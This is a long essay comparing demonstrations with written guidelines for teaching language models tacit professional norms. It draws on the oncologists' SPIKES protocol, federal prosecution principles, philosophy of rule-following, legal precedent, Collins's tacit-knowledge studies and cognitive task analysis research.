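# Teaching AI models unwritten professional norms: demonstrations compared with written rules

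## What a tacit professional norm is, and two ways of teaching one to a model

A professional norm is a standard of conduct that members of a profession follow and hold one another to. Professions write many of their norms down in codes, manuals and protocols. Other norms are tacit, meaning that competent practitioners follow and enforce them but cannot fully state them. People now take medical and legal problems to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, so developers have reason to teach these models tacit norms as well as written ones. The two main ways to do this are with demonstrations and with written guidelines. Demonstrations are recorded or written examples of the behaviour developers want in particular situations. Written guidelines are general instructions, which may be strict rules, broad principles or criteria for grading. Which works better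 depends a good deal on how much of a norm can be put into words, and people disagree about that.

### A doctor and a prosecutor

An oncologist has to tell a patient that a scan shows her chemotherapy has failed and that she will die of her cancer. *SPIKES* (2000), by Baile, Buckman and colleagues, sets out a six-step protocol of the same name for this conversation. The doctor arranges a private setting, finds out what the patient already understands, asks how much she wants to know, gives her the facts, responds to her emotions, and closes with a summary and a plan. The article is still the most frequently accessed in its journal, according to McCollom and Tsang's *Reflecting on 25 years of SPIKES* (2026).

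Parts of this guidance are exact. Baile and colleagues tell doctors to have tissues ready, silence the pager, say "spread" instead of "metastasized", and avoid telling anyone that nothing more can be done. The fifth step is vaguer. The doctor observes the patient's emotion, silently names it, works out its cause, allows "a brief period of time" for her feelings, and then says something that connects the emotion with its cause. In their sample dialogue, the patient cries, and the doctor moves his chair closer, offers a tissue and pauses. A good oncologist pauses long enough for the news to sink in, but not so long that the patient feels abandoned. Baile and colleagues recommend an open question if she sits silent, but leave the doctor to judge how soon to ask it.

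When the same group polled oncologists at a 1998 cancer conference, 52% expected the emotional step to be the hardest of the six, and no other step drew even 20%. Those who had learned from others how to break bad news had mostly learned by watching. About 39% of the doctors polled had only sat in with other clinicians, 5% had only formal teaching, 14% had both, and 42% had neither.

Following the protocol also doesn't guarantee that a doctor behaves well. In interviews for *Participative development and evaluation of a communication skills–training program for oncologists*, patients valued pausing and active listening, but some worried that a doctor who kept strictly to the steps would seem more distant. Some situations also don't fit the steps. In obstetric ultrasound, according to *Breaking Bad News in Obstetrics and Gynecology*, diagnosis and disclosure happen almost simultaneously, which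 leaves no time for the first step, preparing the room and oneself. A good practitioner has to understand the purpose of that step to manage without it.

A prosecutor must decide whether to charge a nineteen-year-old bank clerk who has taken a few hundred dollars from the till. The clerk has no criminal record, and the evidence is sound.

The US Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution* lists nine considerations for deciding whether a case serves a substantial federal interest, among them the seriousness of the offence, the deterrent effect of prosecution, the person's criminal history and personal circumstances, and the probable sentence. A clean record should receive "due consideration in appropriate cases". Extreme youth may count against prosecution, and abuse of a position of trust may count in favour. The clerk is young and has abused a position of trust, and the Department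 does not rank the two factors. It adds that the list is incomplete and that a factor may deserve more weight in one case than in another. *The Code for Crown Prosecutors*, issued by the Crown Prosecution Service in England and Wales, takes a similar approach. Prosecutors first ask whether there is a realistic prospect of conviction, then work through seven questions about the public interest. The questions are "not exhaustive", their weight varies with the facts, and a single factor may outweigh several on the other side.

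So the guidance lists what a prosecutor should consider but doesn't specify how much weight to give each factor. The Department of Justice concedes that the system's success ultimately rests on prosecutors' "character, integrity, sensitivity, and competence".

Prosecutors fill the gap partly by learning from one another. Frederick and Stemen (2012), in *The Anatomy of Discretion*, studied two American county offices through case records, surveys, hypothetical cases and focus groups. Two questions guided the prosecutors: "Can I prove the case?" and "Should I prove the case?" The district attorneys had set few office-wide rules for answering them. Unit supervisors supplied some guidelines, and prosecutors learned the acceptable range of decisions from mentors, roundtable meetings and talk among colleagues. Many said they considered how a conviction would affect the particular defendant, taking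 into account things like employment, parenthood and mental health. In the clerk's case, a prosecutor would ask whether the theft looks like a lapse or the start of a habit, and whether a criminal record would be out of proportion to a few hundred dollars.

### Facts, skills and norms

Both professionals know many facts, such as survival rates or the elements of embezzlement. They also have skills, such as explaining a scan in plain words or drafting an indictment. A norm differs from facts and skills because it concerns what a practitioner ought to do. An oncologist who knows the figures well and can explain them clearly could still do wrong by reciting them to a patient who had asked not to hear them.

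A norm also differs from a regularity in behaviour, because people disapprove of those who break it. Suppose every oncologist in a hospital gives bad news on Tuesday afternoons, because the scans come back on Tuesday mornings. Nobody will mind if a doctor does it on a Wednesday, but colleagues will think less of a doctor they hear has done it in a crowded corridor. Robert Jackson, then US Attorney General, described this kind of enforcement to federal prosecutors in *The Federal Prosecutor* (Jackson, 1940). He said that lawyers are one another's most alert and severe judges, and that they judge the quality of a performance as well as its results.

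The difference matters for any method that learns from behaviour, because professionals regularly do things that their own profession condemns. Prosecutors at all levels of experience told Frederick and Stemen that they sometimes gave in to police pressure and accepted weak cases. One supervisor said that some prosecutors, particularly newer ones, may pursue a minor case to "teach the defendant a lesson". *Professional Socialization in Medicine* (Vaidyanathan, 2015) describes medical students who imitate the seniors they take to be successful. Students can learn care and respect this way, but they can also pick up cynicism and derogatory humour about patients, often without meaning to.

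A perfect imitator would learn all of it. So someone has to choose which behaviour counts as a demonstration, and that person is already applying the norm. There may also be no single norm to learn. More than 85% of the prosecutors Frederick and Stemen surveyed wanted a great deal of consistency in the factors that drive decisions. Yet in one of the two offices, differences between prosecutors' average acceptance rates accounted for roughly a tenth of the variance in which cases went forward, after adjusting for the recorded features of the cases. Some of that may come from workload and other pressures, since the same prosecutors agreed closely on whether to accept hypothetical cases. But a model trained on the real files would learn the effects of those pressures too.

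### Three senses of "tacit"

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Almost everyone who writes about tacit knowledge quotes this line, but it fits at least three different situations, and settling most disputes about teaching tacit norms requires knowing which one applies.

A norm that could be put in a sentence may go unstated because it seems too obvious or because saying it aloud would be awkward. *Prosecutorial Reform and the Myth of Individualized Enforcement* (2025) may provide an example of the second reason. It describes the idea that prosecutors decide each case on its unique circumstances, free of categorical policy, as a myth that helps conventional prosecutors preserve their legitimacy. If so, some offices may have a simple policy on first offenders but prefer to call it individual judgement.

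A norm may be hard to state. Practitioners who sincerely try to explain it leave things out or get things wrong, though someone else could still put it into words. Researchers use methods such as cognitive task analysis, which recovers the steps and decisions that experts omit through structured interviews and observation. In a newer method, a language model reads what experts did and writes a guide itself. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried this with mathematics tutors responding to pupils' mistakes. The guide that a model drew from tutoring conversations led to better responses than one that earlier researchers had built from interviews with expert tutors.

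Cho and colleagues read their result as reaffirming Polanyi, which is right if the point is that experts tell less than they know. But the better guide was also written in words, so whatever tutors' knowledge the model found in the conversations and included in the guide could be put into words, even though the tutors hadn't done so themselves.

The strongest claim is that a norm cannot be stated at all, meaning that no text, however long or well made, would enable a reader without the right experience to act on it correctly. Jackson told the prosecutors that their good qualities were "as elusive and as impossible to define" as a gentleman's, and that anyone who needed telling would not understand. Yet he described those qualities in some detail in the same speech, telling prosecutors to choose the cases where the offence was most flagrant, the public harm greatest and the proof most certain,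 and to seek truth rather than victims. Jackson could answer that only a person who already has a sense of fair play knows how to apply such phrases, and philosophers have argued more generally that no rule determines how it should be applied. But the claim then depends on the reader, and a language model has read an enormous amount about fair play before anyone gives it a rule, so it may not be the sort of reader Jackson had in mind.

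If an expert can't state a norm when asked, the norm is unstated or hard to state, but this is very weak evidence that it cannot be stated. Sustained failure by skilled interviewers and analysts would be better evidence, and one adequate statement of the norm would refute the claim. If a norm is merely unstated, a developer should ask experts for it. If it is hard to state, the developer needs elicitation or a good collection of decisions to analyse. Demonstrations are indispensable only if the norm cannot be stated.

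The oncologist's pause could belong in any of these classes. Perhaps doctors could say "wait until she looks up" but nobody has pressed them to. Perhaps they respond to breathing and posture without noticing that they do, in which case video might reveal the cue. Or they may disagree about what a good pause is. Salmon (2025), in *Clinical Communication*, calls defining good communication "surprisingly difficult and controversial". Better interviewing might help doctors who have trouble putting a norm into words, but it will not resolve a disagreement about what the norm should be.

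### How developers train a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it produces a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. To write, a computer picks a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the function again.

Developers begin with pretraining. They train the model on a vast collection of text, adjusting its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to each fragment of text that actually came next. To predict this text, the model has to learn some medicine from textbooks and something about how people behave at a deathbed from novels. Some developers then add synthetic document training, also called midtraining. They generate articles, memos or stories about how the model should behave and train the model on them in the same way.

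The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts and good responses, perhaps written by experts, and train the model to reproduce the responses. After that, they usually train on preferences or rewards. The model produces several answers to one prompt, a person or another model picks the best or scores each one, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. In this stage, the model learns from evaluations of its own answers rather than from responses supplied to it.

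Finally, anyone using the model can put instructions or examples in the prompt. This doesn't change the model's parameters, and the effect lasts only while the text remains in the model's context.

Demonstrations and written guidelines can enter at every one of these stages.

| Stage | Demonstrations | Written guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Transcripts, case reports, fiction | Textbooks, protocols, codes of conduct |
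| Synthetic document training | Stories of a doctor or prosecutor acting well | Articles and memos explaining how to act and why |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Experts' responses to particular prompts | Instructions that writers follow, or that accompany each training prompt |
| Preferences or rewards | Experts' choices between two answers (verdicts on cases, close kin to demonstrations) | A rubric, meaning a list of scoring criteria, or a constitution, the developer's document on how its model should behave |
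| Prompt | Worked examples | Instructions |

The two methods overlap in practice. If a hospital's writers consult SPIKES while writing sample answers, the model learns the guideline through their demonstrations. Baile and colleagues included a sample dialogue in the SPIKES protocol, so anyone who trains a model on the "rule" also trains it on an example. Pretraining has very likely exposed the model to the protocol, prosecutors' manuals and many courtroom scenes, so any later training adds to what the model has already learned. A short instruction may work well only because it refers to something the model learned from examples during pretraining.

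### The conditions worth comparing

The question "Rules or examples?" is therefore too coarse to test. Five conditions are worth separating, and the clerk's case illustrates roughly what each would involve.

1. Guidelines alone: the model gets the nine federal considerations and the commentary on them.
2. Demonstrations alone: it gets several hundred past files on first offenders, each with the decision that a respected prosecutor made.
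3. Demonstrations with reasons: each file also includes the prosecutor's explanation. Such material exists, since the Department of Justice expects a memorandum explaining the charges in all but the most routine indictments, and a record of the reasons whenever a prosecutor declines a case.
4. Guidelines derived from demonstrations: a researcher or another model studies the files and writes down the policy that seems to lie behind them, and the trained model sees only that text.
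5. Both together: it gets the official considerations and the files.

If derived guidelines work better than the experts' own, the problem was how the experts described their practice, not a limit of language. If demonstrations work better than guidelines derived from them, the guidelines left something out, though a better analyst might have kept it. Adding reasons bears on a separate weakness of examples, underdetermination, which means that any finite set of examples fits more than one way of handling new cases. A prosecutor who drops the clerk's case may have done so because of the clean record, the small sum or the bank's reluctance to testify. The decision looks the same in the file whichever reason applied, but the three reasons would lead to different decisions about the next clerk.

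A comparison also needs a model that receives neither demonstrations nor rules, to show how much it had already learned in pretraining. Testing demonstrations and rules separately is hard. When Cho and colleagues gave their guides to human novices, everyone saw the same three conversations with expert replies, including the group without a guide. Those with a guide also read explanations of how the experts' replies applied it. That part of the study therefore compares examples plus explained guidance with examples alone, and has no group that worked only from written guidance.

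## Philosophical arguments about what rules and examples can convey

Jackson said that anyone who needed to be told what makes a good prosecutor would not understand the answer. Several philosophers have made serious arguments for a similar view, that people cannot work out how to act well from rules alone. Most of the arguments are good, but nearly all of them count against examples too. People who favour demonstrations over written guidelines often use these arguments, which support their position much less than they think.

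### Ryle's regress

Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, attacked the idea that acting intelligently means consulting a truth about how to act and then carrying it out. His main argument goes like this:

1. Suppose people act intelligently only when they first consider a rule and then apply it.
2. Considering and applying a rule is itself something people do intelligently or stupidly.
3. To apply the rule intelligently, then, a person must first consider a further rule about applying it, then another about applying that one, without end.
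4. Nobody could get through such a series, yet people do act intelligently. So the supposition is false.

Ryle imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid one every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The stupid player can then recite them all, but he may still play badly, because he doesn't think of the right maxim when he needs it or can't see which move it favours. Another maxim about when to use the others wouldn't solve this, because he could misapply that too. A junior doctor is in the same position if she can recite the six steps of SPIKES, a protocol for breaking bad news, but doesn't notice that her patient has stopped listening.

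Ryle's argument works against that picture of intelligence, but it doesn't show that know-how can't be put into words. He grants that it is "always possible in principle, if not in practice" to explain why a competent person succeeds. He denies only that hearing the explanation makes the hearer competent. He thinks rules are useful to learners, calling them "banisters for toddlers". In his view, people acquire skills through exercises, corrected by criticism and inspired by "examples and precepts".

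Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, points out that following an instruction manual takes skills, such as knowing how to use a screwdriver. If those skills also needed instructions, the regress would never end, so some skills must work without instructions. A reader who has them can learn a great deal from a manual. In the chess story, records of a thousand games would fail the clever player's opponent just as the maxims do, because he could memorise every move and still not see which game resembles the position on the board.

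Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson reject Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that, and their argument in *Knowing How* (2001) starts from grammar. "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" has the same structure as "Hannah knows where to find a bicycle", and knowing where to find one is plainly knowing a fact, for instance that there is one in the shed. By analogy, Hannah knows how to ride if she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride. They answer Ryle's regress argument by denying that people must consider a fact before using it, since someone who knows that a door opens when you turn the knob just turns the knob. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* is more sympathetic to Ryle, but agrees that his argument doesn't refute the view that grasping propositions, as a state of mind, makes an action intelligent.

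Even if Stanley and Williamson are right that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact, it doesn't follow that a book could teach someone to ride a bicycle. A bystander can watch Hannah, who knows how to ride, correctly think "that is a way for me to ride", and still fall off when he tries. Stanley and Williamson reply that Hannah grasps the fact under a "practical mode of presentation", which means, roughly, that she thinks of that way of riding as someone who can do it would. Critics object that this reintroduces know-how under another name. Either way, people can't learn a fact from a page if they can grasp it only in this practical way, so the dispute settles very little about teaching, though it matters for theories of knowledge.

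### Plus and quus

Ryle's weak player applies his rules badly, whereas Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who applies a rule with perfect consistency, but not the rule the teacher meant. Told to "add 2", the pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008. He insists that he is going on in the same way.

Saul Kripke turned this into a sceptical argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, he presented it as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke", without claiming Wittgenstein would have endorsed it. The argument relies on an invented operation called quus. In *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, Sider defines x quus y as x plus y if both numbers are less than 57, and as 5 otherwise.

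| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 and 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

In one thought experiment, a woman who has never added a number as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic asks how she knows that "+" didn't mean "quus" all along. Quus matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5.

1. She has done only finitely many sums, and every answer she gave is correct for both plus and quus.
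2. She may say that she was following a rule, such as "count the two heaps together". But she has also used the word "count" only finitely many times, and it too could have meant something that departs from counting once a heap reaches 57.
3. She may say that she was always disposed to answer 125. But a disposition fixes what she will say, mistakes included, and the sceptic asked what she ought to say.
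4. So no fact about her past answers, her instructions to herself or her dispositions makes it true that she meant plus.

Kripke's own solution is that we say someone means plus when her answers agree with those of the people around her. That may only move the problem from the individual to the community, which has also done finitely many sums. Wright (1984) holds that the community ultimately does no better than the individual at securing objective meaning.

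If Kripke's sceptical puzzle refutes written guidelines, it refutes demonstrations too. People sometimes cite it as a reason to distrust rules, but the sceptic begins by challenging examples, and the rule introduced to defend them fails for the same reason they did. Verheggen notes in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40* that the puzzle extends to every linguistic expression.

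Nobody adds by quus, but the first step of the argument matters for teaching because it shows that a finite set of examples fits more than one rule. If each of the nine federal considerations about charging is treated as simply present or absent, there are 2⁹, or 512, kinds of case. A policy assigns "charge" or "decline" to each kind, so there are 2⁵¹² possible policies. If a learner sees 300 files, all of different kinds and all decided by one consistent prosecutor, 2²¹² policies still fit every file.

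If the teacher then tells the learner that only three of the considerations matter, and names them, eight kinds of case are left, and eight well-chosen files settle the policy completely. That one sentence narrows the possible policies far more than hundreds of files could, but only because it is true and the learner understands it as the teacher meant it. A prosecutor who misdescribed her own practice would rule out the right policy along with the wrong ones.

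Real learners find some ways of continuing from a rule or example natural and never think of the others. If they treated all 2²¹² policies as equally likely, they couldn't learn anything from examples. How well demonstrations or written rules work depends heavily on which continuations the learner finds natural.

### McDowell on virtue

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, holds that this sense of what is natural is most of what a moral education provides. He argues that a good person, such as a kind one, reliably sees what a situation requires of her. If her knowledge were a code, anyone could work out the right act by applying its principles to the facts. But however subtle the code, in some cases applying it mechanically will seem wrong even to the person who wrote it, and not because she has changed her mind. McDowell concludes that no code captures what a good person knows.

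McDowell's argument in "Virtue and Reason" depends on the claim that any code of conduct will eventually meet cases where applying it mechanically seems wrong, and he doesn't prove this. He says that codification should look "quite implausible" to an unprejudiced eye, and cites Aristotle's view that the best generalizations about conduct hold only for the most part. He then uses Wittgenstein's example of a pupil told to "add 2" to attack the assumption that consistent behaviour must have a formula behind it. This removes one reason for believing in a formula but doesn't show that none exists.

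The word "mechanically" also limits the argument's scope. The Department of Justice expects prosecutors to use judgement in applying its nine considerations, and McDowell doesn't object to guidance of that kind. A professional norm is much narrower than virtue, so it may be codifiable even if virtue isn't. McDowell would resist this, because he thinks nobody can fully possess one virtue without the rest. On his view, an oncologist can't be properly gentle without knowing when a patient's right to the truth comes before her feelings, which takes fairness as well as kindness. He may be right about the ideal oncologist, but a hospital would accept one who falls short of that ideal.

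McDowell writes that a pupil is "told, or shown, what to do in a few instances", along with some talk about why. The talk never amounts to a complete principle, and the examples only work for someone who can supply the "and so on". The pupil learns to see which fact matters. For example, a good person who learns on the way to a party that a friend is in trouble sees the friend's trouble as the thing to act on. McDowell thinks no advance ranking of friends and parties would get every such case right. He is the philosopher people most often quote against rules, and he recommends teaching through examples with reasons attached, as lawyers have taught one another for centuries.

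### Rules, standards and precedent in law

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart compared teaching by rule with teaching by example. A father can tell his son that men and boys must take off their hats in church, or he can take off his own and tell the boy to do the same. The boy who is watching has to guess whether it matters which hand his father used, how quickly he did it, or that he put the hat under the seat.

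General rules can be unclear in unusual cases. A by-law that forbids vehicles in a park, for example, covers cars but might not cover bicycles or toy cars with electric motors. Hart called this feature of general terms open texture, meaning that they have a core of settled instances and a fringe of doubtful ones. He gave two reasons why better drafting can't remove it. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and so they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. Whoever banned vehicles was thinking about peace and quiet, and had never weighed it against the pleasure of children in toy cars. Further rules of interpretation don't help much, since they consist of general words too. Hart concluded that examples and general language differ far less in how well they settle unusual cases than they first appear to.

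In 1958, Lon Fuller objected to an earlier version of the park example. He imagined local patriots wanting to mount a working army truck on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it's doubtful that the by-law should keep it out. Fuller argued that people need to know what a rule is for even when its words are clear. This supports giving reasons along with rules, just as McDowell's argument supports giving them along with examples.

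Guidance may also be vague because making it precise would take too much work. Louis Kaplow, in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), defined a rule as a law whose content officials settle before people act, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, and a standard as one whose content a court settles afterwards, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed. Rules take more work to write, while standards take more work each time someone applies them. In the simplest version, if a rule takes F more hours to draft and saves c hours at each use, it makes up the drafting time after F/c uses. With 500 extra hours of drafting and half an hour saved each time, that is 1,000 uses. Rules are therefore worth writing for common situations but not for rare ones. The Department of Justice may have left its nine considerations unranked only because ranking them for every kind of case wasn't worth the time,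 so the lack of a ranking is poor evidence that nobody could produce one.

Precedent lets courts put off some of that work until a case arrives. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman said she had found the remains of a snail in her ginger beer. A friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract with anyone, but the House of Lords held that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to the consumer. The result alone fits a rule about snails, opaque bottles, or food and drink. In his published reasons, Lord Atkin wrote much more broadly that people must take reasonable care not to injure those whom they can foresee their acts will closely affect. In 1935 the Privy Council applied the case to a man who had developed a skin disease from chemicals left in his woollen underwear. A learner who had seen only the result in *Donoghue* might have thought it didn't apply to clothing.

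The reasons didn't settle everything, and judges spent decades arguing about whether the duty covered purely financial losses. Later courts also don't treat a judge's wording like a statute. They read it against the facts and may distinguish a new case that differs in a way that matters. Still, reasons seem to matter, since juries, which give verdicts without them, set no precedents. For teaching, precedent is evidence that examples with reasons can sustain a demanding practice among people with years of legal training. Nobody has run a legal system both with and without the examples, so precedent can't show how those people would have done with the reasons alone.

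### Collins and the laser builders

All these writers assume that the learner already has a lot in common with the teacher. The sociologist Harry Collins has spent about fifty years studying how people acquire this common ground, starting with scientists who were learning to build a laser.

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. The next year Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Collins reports in *The TEA Set* (1974) that nobody he had spoken to had succeeded from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports. The successful laboratories had visited people with a working laser, telephoned them or taken on someone who knew how to build one. Often they needed more than one visit.

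The details suggest that the knowledge went unwritten because scientists withheld some of it and hadn't yet understood other parts, not because it was impossible to put into words. Scientists were competing, and one said that he told visitors the truth, "but not the whole truth". The builders also didn't understand their own machines. One laboratory gave up on machining its electrodes to the exact curves its source had supplied, yet two others built working lasers, one with electrodes filed roughly to shape and the other with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe another hidden factor. The wire from a heavy capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, which took only a sentence to say once somebody had understood it. Builders who copied a working laser mounted the capacitor just above the electrode,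 and so got a short wire without knowing that it mattered. Builders who worked from a circuit diagram stood the capacitor on the bench, and their lasers failed.

Collins now calls knowledge of this sort relational. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he explains that it is tacit "for no deep reason": someone is keeping a secret, or doesn't realise what the other person needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, depends on the human body, and he thinks science could in principle make it explicit. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and he thinks nobody can make it explicit "as far as we can foresee". A machine can do much of a master baker's work, but judging how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable takes collective knowledge. It also takes collective knowledge to see why hitting an opponent with a baseball bat isn't a right move in martial arts,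 even if it would win the fight.

Collins's categories are useful but disputed. *Tacit knowledge and its antonyms* (2012) argues that he confuses knowledge of a process with the process itself because he misreads Wittgenstein on rules. An engineer's equations for a moving bicycle describe what the cyclist does, but they needn't be what the cyclist knows. Most real skills also mix the three kinds of tacit knowledge. The oncologist's pause may depend on an unmentioned cue (relational) or a response to breathing (somatic), but it also requires a sense of how long a silence can last in that country before it seems cold (collective).

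On this account, a model trained on text can acquire relational knowledge only after someone has written it down. Somatic knowledge is less of an obstacle than one might expect. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, argues that people who immerse themselves enough in a group's talk can pass as members under questioning, even if they have never done what the group does. If so, a model might learn to discuss surgery like a surgeon without ever having operated.

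Collins expects models to fall short on collective knowledge. In his account, children learn a moral code in a family, from a few people who agree about most things, long before they can read. A language model learns first from the internet, where fringe opinions look much like mainstream ones, and developers correct it afterwards. Collins admits that part of his account of infants is speculative, and he was writing about ChatGPT as it was in 2023.

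Collins's best evidence comes from physics. He sent gravitational-wave physicists a competently written paper that criticised their detectors, and they recognised it as fringe work and ignored it. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists acquire this kind of judgement by talking in small, closed groups, which models can't join. They concede that people could feed some of that talk to a model, and that models able to handle speech might one day learn as apprentices do, if they were exposed to it in a properly structured way.

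But the physicists could say a lot about why they had ignored the paper. Seven of the eight reasons on Collins's list came from them, including that they had never heard of the journal or the author, and that the journal's contributors mostly cited one another. They couldn't supply a threshold, such as how much mutual citation is too much, but that gap is much smaller than the whole of their judgement. The Department of Justice leaves the same gap between its list of considerations and a decision.

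### What is left to test

These arguments show that no text or set of cases can be complete enough to teach a learner who brings nothing to it. They don't show that demonstrations work better than guidelines for a learner who brings a lot, and they can't establish how much a particular learner brings.

Still, several of their claims lead to predictions. If McDowell is right about a norm, people who revise a written guideline after every failure should keep finding new exceptions at about the same rate, whereas if the norm is codifiable, they should eventually stop finding them. If Collins is right, learners who have only published text should do worst on the norms that a profession passes on in conversation, and transcripts of that conversation should help. And if reasons affect how past cases apply to new ones, as they seem to in precedent, two learners who study identical cases with different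 reasons should decide new cases differently when those reasons support different outcomes. Researchers can test this even with a trivial preference, such as for one cheese over another.

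## Studies of what experts leave out and what learners gain from being told or shown

A developer who wants a written guideline on breaking bad news will probably start by asking oncologists how they do it. Psychologists have spent decades testing how reliable such answers are. People are often wrong about their own reasons, and experts leave out a lot when they explain their work, but proper questioning brings out much of what is missing. One well-chosen sentence can sometimes help a learner a great deal.

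### Mistaken reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) collected experiments in which people misjudged the causes of their own behaviour. In one, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by about four to one. According to the blog post *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*, none of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when the researchers suggested it.

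Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explaining a choice often infer a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would, rather than finding the actual cause by introspection. If prosecutors do the same, one who dropped a bank clerk's case because she had forty other files might sincerely cite the clerk's clean record, since that is a respectable reason. A model trained on her decisions and stated reasons would then wrongly learn that the clean record led her to drop the case.

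Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked participants to pick the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then secretly swapped the photographs, handed over the rejected face and asked why the participant had chosen it. Most participants didn't notice the swap and explained a choice they had never made. The researchers found very few differences in wording between these explanations and explanations of real choices, which suggests that fluency is poor evidence that an explanation is accurate.

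It is less clear how much of this applies to professionals. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who treat the stocking experiment as proof that introspection is untrustworthy misunderstand what introspection is supposed to report on. Earlier critics complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and a reanalysis of one of Nisbett's own experiments found that participants did have some access to them. The stocking experiment is also an odd test, because participants had no good reason to prefer any pair. A prosecutor's cases really do differ, and she has to defend her decisions to supervisors who know the files. These experiments give developers grounds for checking experts' reasons against their decisions, but they can't show how often the reasons will be wrong.

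### Rules for expert systems

Programmers ran into a related problem in the 1970s, when they began building expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules taken from specialists. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, called acquiring this knowledge the field's bottleneck. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck describe a typical interview, in which the programmer reads a textbook rule back to the specialist, who agrees with it but adds that anyone who has seen enough patients knows it doesn't always hold. Before long, the rules are at risk of turning into thousands of special cases.

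That sounds like McDowell's prediction that people will keep finding exceptions to any code of conduct. But the builders of MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics, made progress by running the program on a case, letting doctors object to its conclusion, tracing the objection to a particular rule, and then changing that rule or adding another. In a blinded test that Victor Yu and colleagues published in 1979, specialists in infectious disease rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions for meningitis acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five Stanford faculty members. So a few hundred rules were enough to match specialists in this narrow area, although the specialists could supply many of those rules only when they saw from a case what was missing.

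### The 70% figure

Writers on medical training often say that experts omit about 70% of what they know when they explain a procedure. The figure comes from studies of a few surgeons and originally meant something narrower.

Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a femoral artery shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past an injury in the thigh. Four described the procedure from memory, and five described it with instruments and visual aids. The researchers interviewed the tenth, chosen at random, using cognitive task analysis, and an eleventh surgeon approved the resulting protocol. The four who worked from memory left out nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps.

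In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), Sullivan and colleagues filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. They compared the transcripts with a "gold standard" list of 46 steps, which they had drawn up using task-analysis interviews with three other surgeons. They counted a step as omitted if it was on the list but not in the surgeon's teaching.

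| Kind of step | Number on the list | Average number omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Actions | 27 | 14 (51%) |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 (73%) |

The result for decisions therefore rests on three surgeons and five steps, or fifteen chances to mention a decision, and the surgeons missed about eleven of them. They were better at naming actions, but explained how to carry out an action only 13% of the time.

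Other writers have since made the claim much broader. Yates, Feldon and Clark, in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, apply the 70% figure to the decisions in any complex task. Anderson, deMeireles and colleagues, in *Cognitive Training in Orthopaedic Surgery* (2021), apply it to all "relevant knowledge" that surgeons teach. Frerejean, van Merriënboer and colleagues, in *Critical design choices in healthcare simulation education* (2023), put it the other way round: when clinicians teach, they can call to mind only some 30% of the strategies and decisions that have become automatic for them. Applying the figure to bad news or charging decisions extends it further still.

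Neither study of surgeons counted norms. Some decision steps may have contained one, since deciding when to give up on a gentler method depends partly on how much risk a patient should bear, but the researchers didn't separate such judgments from technical ones. They also counted a surgeon who doesn't mention a step because any trained listener would take it for granted the same as one who has forgotten doing it. They could count an omission only if somebody had already put the missing step into words, so their method can show that experts fail to state what they know, but it can't detect knowledge that nobody can state.

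### What better questioning recovers

Cognitive task analysis covers more than a hundred methods, and most of them rely on specific questions, such as what the surgeon would do if the bleeding didn't stop, or how a beginner would go wrong at this point. When Sullivan and colleagues interviewed the three surgeons they had filmed, the surgeons described 20 of the 46 steps without prompting and 31 with it. An interviewer who talked to only one of them would still have missed about a third of the steps, which is a good reason to interview several.

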